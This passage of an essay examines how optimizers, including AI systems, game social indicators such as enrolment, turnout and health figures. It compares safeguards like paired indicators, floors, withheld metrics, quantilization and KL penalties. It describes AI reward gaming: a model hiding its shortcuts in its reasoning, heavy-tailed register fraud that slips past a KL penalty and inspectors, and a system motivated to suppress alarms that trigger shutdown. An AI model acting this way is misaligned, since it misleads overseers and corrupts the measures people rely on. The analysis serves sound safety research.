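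Resistance to gaming is not one of the eight criteria. One criterion covers the effects of optimizing a measure, but only whether this would exhaust the planet's resources. Another may even make gaming easier, because Alkire and colleagues want any improvement in an indicator to change the index predictably. This predictability helps honest and dishonest planners equally in deciding what to do first.

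### Many indicators or one?

Adding indicators reduces the harm from leaving things out. Manheim points out that if a school is judged half on reading and half on arithmetic, science, art and sport count for nothing, and even a rough measure of time spent on art would give the school less reason to cut it. Indicators can also conflict with one another, which makes cheating harder. But adding more is little help if the same trick works on all of them. Testing ten subjects instead of two achieves nothing if pupils can get the answers, and the extra tests take time away from lessons.

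Combining indicators can also cancel out some of their errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that this might weaken Goodhart's law, but leave the question for future work. If four indicators have independent errors of the same size, their average has a typical error half as large. However, four figures from the same ministry are unlikely to have independent errors, and one large falsehood can still distort the average. If someone adds 40 points to one of the four, the average rises by 10.

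The drawback of a dashboard is that a government can choose which parts to talk about. Suppose its policies have no effect, and each of the 31 indicators is equally likely to get better or worse, independently of the others. The government still has a 98% chance of having at least ten improvements to announce. A long list is also easy to ignore. New Zealand's dashboard has 62 indicators and Britain's has 59, and probably few voters follow either. A single index is harder to ignore or quote selectively, but one badly designed component can let someone raise the whole score.

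An AI system cannot maximize a dashboard until someone decides what it should do when one indicator rises and another falls. Weighting the indicators turns the dashboard into an index. Without weights, the system could make only changes that worsened none of the 31 indicators, which would rule out most budgets. It makes more sense to have the system optimize a short list of indicators and use the rest to check what it does.

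### Pairs that expose gaming

The most useful check on an indicator is a second indicator that gets worse when someone games the first. Suppose a school has 100 pupils, and an unannounced inspector finds 90 of them in class. If the school adds 30 invented pupils to its register, enrolment rises by 30%, but attendance falls from 90% to 69%. Reading scores from a household survey would be a weaker check, because invented pupils would not lower them.

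The same idea works for other indicators:

| Indicator | A way to game it | Partner that would get worse |
|---|---|---|
| People with health insurance | Hand out cards for clinics with no doctors | Share of insured people who were ill and got no care |
| Births in a health facility | Bring women to wards with untrained staff | Share of emergencies in facilities that staff treated too late or wrongly |
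| Turnout | Shame people into voting | Share of voters who report pressure in an anonymous survey |
| Spare time | Lay people off | Share of people who want more paid work than they can get |

Someone other than the optimizer has to collect the partner figure, and it is better not to reward the optimizer for it. Once the reward depends on both figures, the pair becomes a small index, and the optimizer has a reason to game both. A school could pay children to turn up when it expected an inspection, or an AI system could persuade voters that the pressure had been friendly advice. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning had a similar effect: the model learned to mention its shortcuts less while taking more of them.

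### Floors

With a floor, the AI gets no further reward for raising an indicator above a set level. This fits Nussbaum's theory well because the theory sets a threshold for each capability.

Floors would help in the earlier example of an AI system that divides ten units of effort among four goods but is scored only on health and schooling. Without a limit, the system ended up 29% below the true value of an even split. If the reward stopped at 2.5 units each for health and schooling, the system would have no reason to give either more than an even share. Even if the designers mistakenly set the floors at 4 units each, the loss would be only 5%.

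Manheim gives the example of salespeople, who are less likely to steal credit from colleagues or pester customers if their bonus depends on reaching a set figure. But floors can make people complacent. Under some climate agreements, countries that had met their emissions targets had no reason to go further. Limits can also become targets. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. Similarly, a ministry that has to give every child six years of school may stop trying to provide a seventh.

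A floor should apply to each person, since a national average can reach the required level while many people remain far below it. A per-person floor brings back the MPI's bias towards people just short of the cutoff, but giving extra weight to the largest shortfalls would reduce that bias.

### Rotating and withheld indicators

Officials cannot easily game an indicator if they don't know which one will count. Exam boards rely on this when they write new questions every year. According to Manheim, people tend to work out a secret indicator by seeing who gets rewarded, and managers whose results depend on it may leak it. Choosing the indicators after the fact avoids leaks, but a minister could then pick whichever made the government look good.

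A public lottery would avoid most of these problems. A government could publish 40 possible indicators in January and, after the year ends, draw ten to decide officials' bonuses. An official who gamed one indicator would have only a one-in-four chance of benefiting. Officials who made real improvements would face less uncertainty, because better schools or clinics tend to raise several indicators at once. Voters could still see all 40 results. However, some officials would miss a bonus through bad luck and would reasonably call this unfair.

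Keeping the indicators secret has a more serious drawback, because voters cannot hold a government to a target they have never seen. This matters less when the indicator tests an AI system, but such an indicator is harder to keep secret. A system with internet access could find anything the public can read. Even if it couldn't, a developer who repeatedly trained it on its results would gradually teach it what raises its score on the hidden indicator. A withheld indicator is therefore best left out of training and used only for a final check.

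### Revision by the people measured

Indicators need revising because they become less reliable over time, as Colombia's did, and because people change their minds about what matters. The United Nations reports that the pandemic led Britain to emphasize inequality more in its indicators, including the gender pay gap and unpaid care.

The UN expert group wants statisticians and other specialists to review its dashboard regularly, with public discussions after each year's results. This lets people comment but leaves the decisions to experts. Sen's view of public argument seems to require a larger public role. For example, a randomly chosen citizens' panel could meet every five years with the power to add, drop or reweight indicators.

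Revision can also be used to drop an indicator because its results are poor. Setting revision dates in advance would make that kind of removal harder, as would publishing the old and new versions together for several years. Publishing both would also show how much of any improvement came from the new definition, which was hard to tell in Mexico. An AI system whose reward depends on the index should not advise the panel.

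### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

Even well-chosen indicators have errors, and a system that always takes the highest-scoring plan will tend to find them. Soft maximization means favouring higher-scoring plans without always taking the top one. In Heitzig and Potham's version, the chance of choosing a plan is proportional to 2^(*β* × score), where *β* sets how hard the system maximizes. If three plans score 1, 2 and 3, the system chooses the one scoring 3 57% of the time when *β* = 1 and 97% of the time when *β* = 5.

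Soft maximization protects only weakly against large errors, though. If a fault in the data gave a useless fourth plan a score of 13, even the system with *β* = 1 would choose it 99.8% of the time.

Quantilization avoids this problem because it uses only the plans' ranking. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from a top share, such as the top 10%.

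Suppose human planners would typically come up with 1,000 plans for raising reading scores. Of these, 999 are honest and produce real gains, spread evenly between 0 and 10 points. The other plan gives pupils the answers, which produces the highest score but teaches them nothing.

| How the system chooses | Chance that it cheats | Average real gain when it doesn't (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all plans | 0.1% | 5.0 |
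| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 9.5 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | 10.0 |
| Highest score | 100% | – |

Choosing from the top 10% of actions gives almost all the available benefit with little risk. Narrowing the choice to the top 1% adds only half a point but makes cheating ten times as likely. Taylor proved more generally that the expected harm from choosing from the top 10% is at most ten times that of choosing an ordinary action at random, and at most a hundred times for the top 1%.

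How well the limit works depends on the ordinary actions it draws from. If 100 of the 1,000 plans involved cheating and these scored highest, the top 10% would contain nothing else. This could easily happen where head teachers already pad their registers. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy set of actions would come from, and there is no general answer. The risk also grows with repetition, since a system with a 1% chance of cheating on each of a hundred independent decisions has a 63% chance of cheating at least once. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

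*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a related result for an agent that explores every possible state of its world, then settles in one picked at random from those with high observed rewards. The agent loses little if only a small fraction of states give false rewards. But a government could not let an AI system try every possible policy first, including the disastrous ones.

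### Staying close to a baseline

Another approach is to penalize a system for departing from its usual behaviour. Developers often do this when they train a chatbot on people's preferences, subtracting from its reward a penalty that grows as its behaviour moves away from what it was before. The usual penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

divergence = the sum, over all possible actions, of *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*)

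where *P* is the probability of an action now and *Q* its probability under the baseline. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. It becomes large if the system often does things it used to do very rarely.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this protection can fail if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. By making enormous errors slightly more common, a system can then earn arbitrarily high reward with a penalty arbitrarily close to zero, while doing no more good than the baseline.

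Suppose an AI system manages school registers and earns a reward for each pupil it adds. Under ordinary practice, one decision in a million adds more than 1,000 false pupils, and one in ten billion adds more than 100,000. The system could raise enrolment in either of these ways:

| False lists | How often it adds one | Pupils gained per decision, on average | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 pupils | 1 in 100 decisions | At least 10 | 0.082 |
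| More than 100,000 pupils | 1 in 10,000 decisions | At least 10 | 0.0013 |

The larger fraud gains at least as much and incurs a far smaller penalty. An inspector who looked at a few hundred decisions would probably see nothing unusual.

Limiting the reward for each decision prevents this. If no decision could earn credit for more than 50 pupils, the system would need to add false lists in a fifth of its decisions to gain an average of ten pupils per decision, and the divergence would rise to about 1.06. Limiting only the reward for the overall average would not work, because the system could reach that limit with a few huge frauds and then avoid real improvements, which would also increase its divergence from the baseline.

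The result shows that such behaviour is possible, not that training will produce it. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors have light tails and are independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets true value rise without limit. The two language reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. That is reassuring for chatbots of that period, but school registers may be very different.

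Quantilization can also fail if the top share it chooses from is too small. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of the goal and have much heavier tails, then as the selection threshold rises, the average goal value among the chosen options falls back to what it would be with no selection. For an indicator that has a correlation of 0.9 with its goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb would allow a quantilizer to choose from roughly the top half. In the reading example, the average real gain would then be about 7.5 points instead of 9.5.

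Staying close to ordinary behaviour can also mean missing large benefits. Abolishing school fees was once an unusual policy, so a system that imitated finance ministries would rarely have proposed it. Where custom keeps girls out of school, the baseline is unjust, and a penalty for departing from that baseline slows the changes that would give those girls more freedom.

### Caution, constraints and alarms

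A system can also penalize plans with uncertain results, as Heitzig and Potham's power metric does. In the simplest version of their formula, a plan that is certain to leave one person with 2 bits of power scores 2. A gamble with an even chance of 4 bits or none has the same average but scores only 0.9. This penalty protects people only against risks that the system's model includes. If the model confidently predicts that a dangerous plan is safe, the penalty won't apply. The penalty may also lead the system to reject a promising vaccine programme just because nobody has tried it before.

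Heitzig and Potham also mention using their metric as a constraint instead of an objective. The system would pursue some other goal but could not let people's power fall below its starting level. For example, a system planning bus routes might look for the cheapest network that left no district with worse access to schools and clinics. Raising the access figure further would not help it meet its goal, so it would have much less reason to game the figure, though it would still have a reason if the cheapest possible network would break the constraint. Heitzig and Potham also warn that the constraint might be impossible to meet.

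Some harms should be prohibited rather than scored. The UN expert group says that torture and forced disappearances "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics" and calls for strong institutional safeguards against them. An AI system should not be able to offset a forced disappearance with gains on other indicators, such as better schools.

The most modest use of an indicator is as an alarm that tells people to investigate. Manheim compares this to a noise from a car engine, which is a very good sign that something is wrong but rarely shows what. But false alarms become a problem when there are many indicators. If each of 31 independent indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, there is an 80% chance of at least one that year. Reducing that to 5% would require lowering each indicator's chance to about 1 in 600, and the alarms would then miss more real problems.

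Alarms can also turn into targets. England's phonics check began as a way to find young children who might struggle with reading, but it soon came to be used to judge schools. The same could happen if a developer shut down or retrained an AI system whenever an alarm went off, since the system would then have a reason to prevent alarms. It would be safer to investigate each alarm and act only on the findings.

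The case for limiting optimizers in these ways rests mainly on proofs, simulations and tests on language models. Heitzig and Potham leave tests in large settings with real people to later work, and Kwa and colleagues did not study social indicators. Researchers could run a first test without putting anyone at risk by taking one of the models that already simulate government budgets and adding officials who raise indicators without improving services. They could then compare how simulated people fare under a maximizer, a quantilizer and a system with floors.
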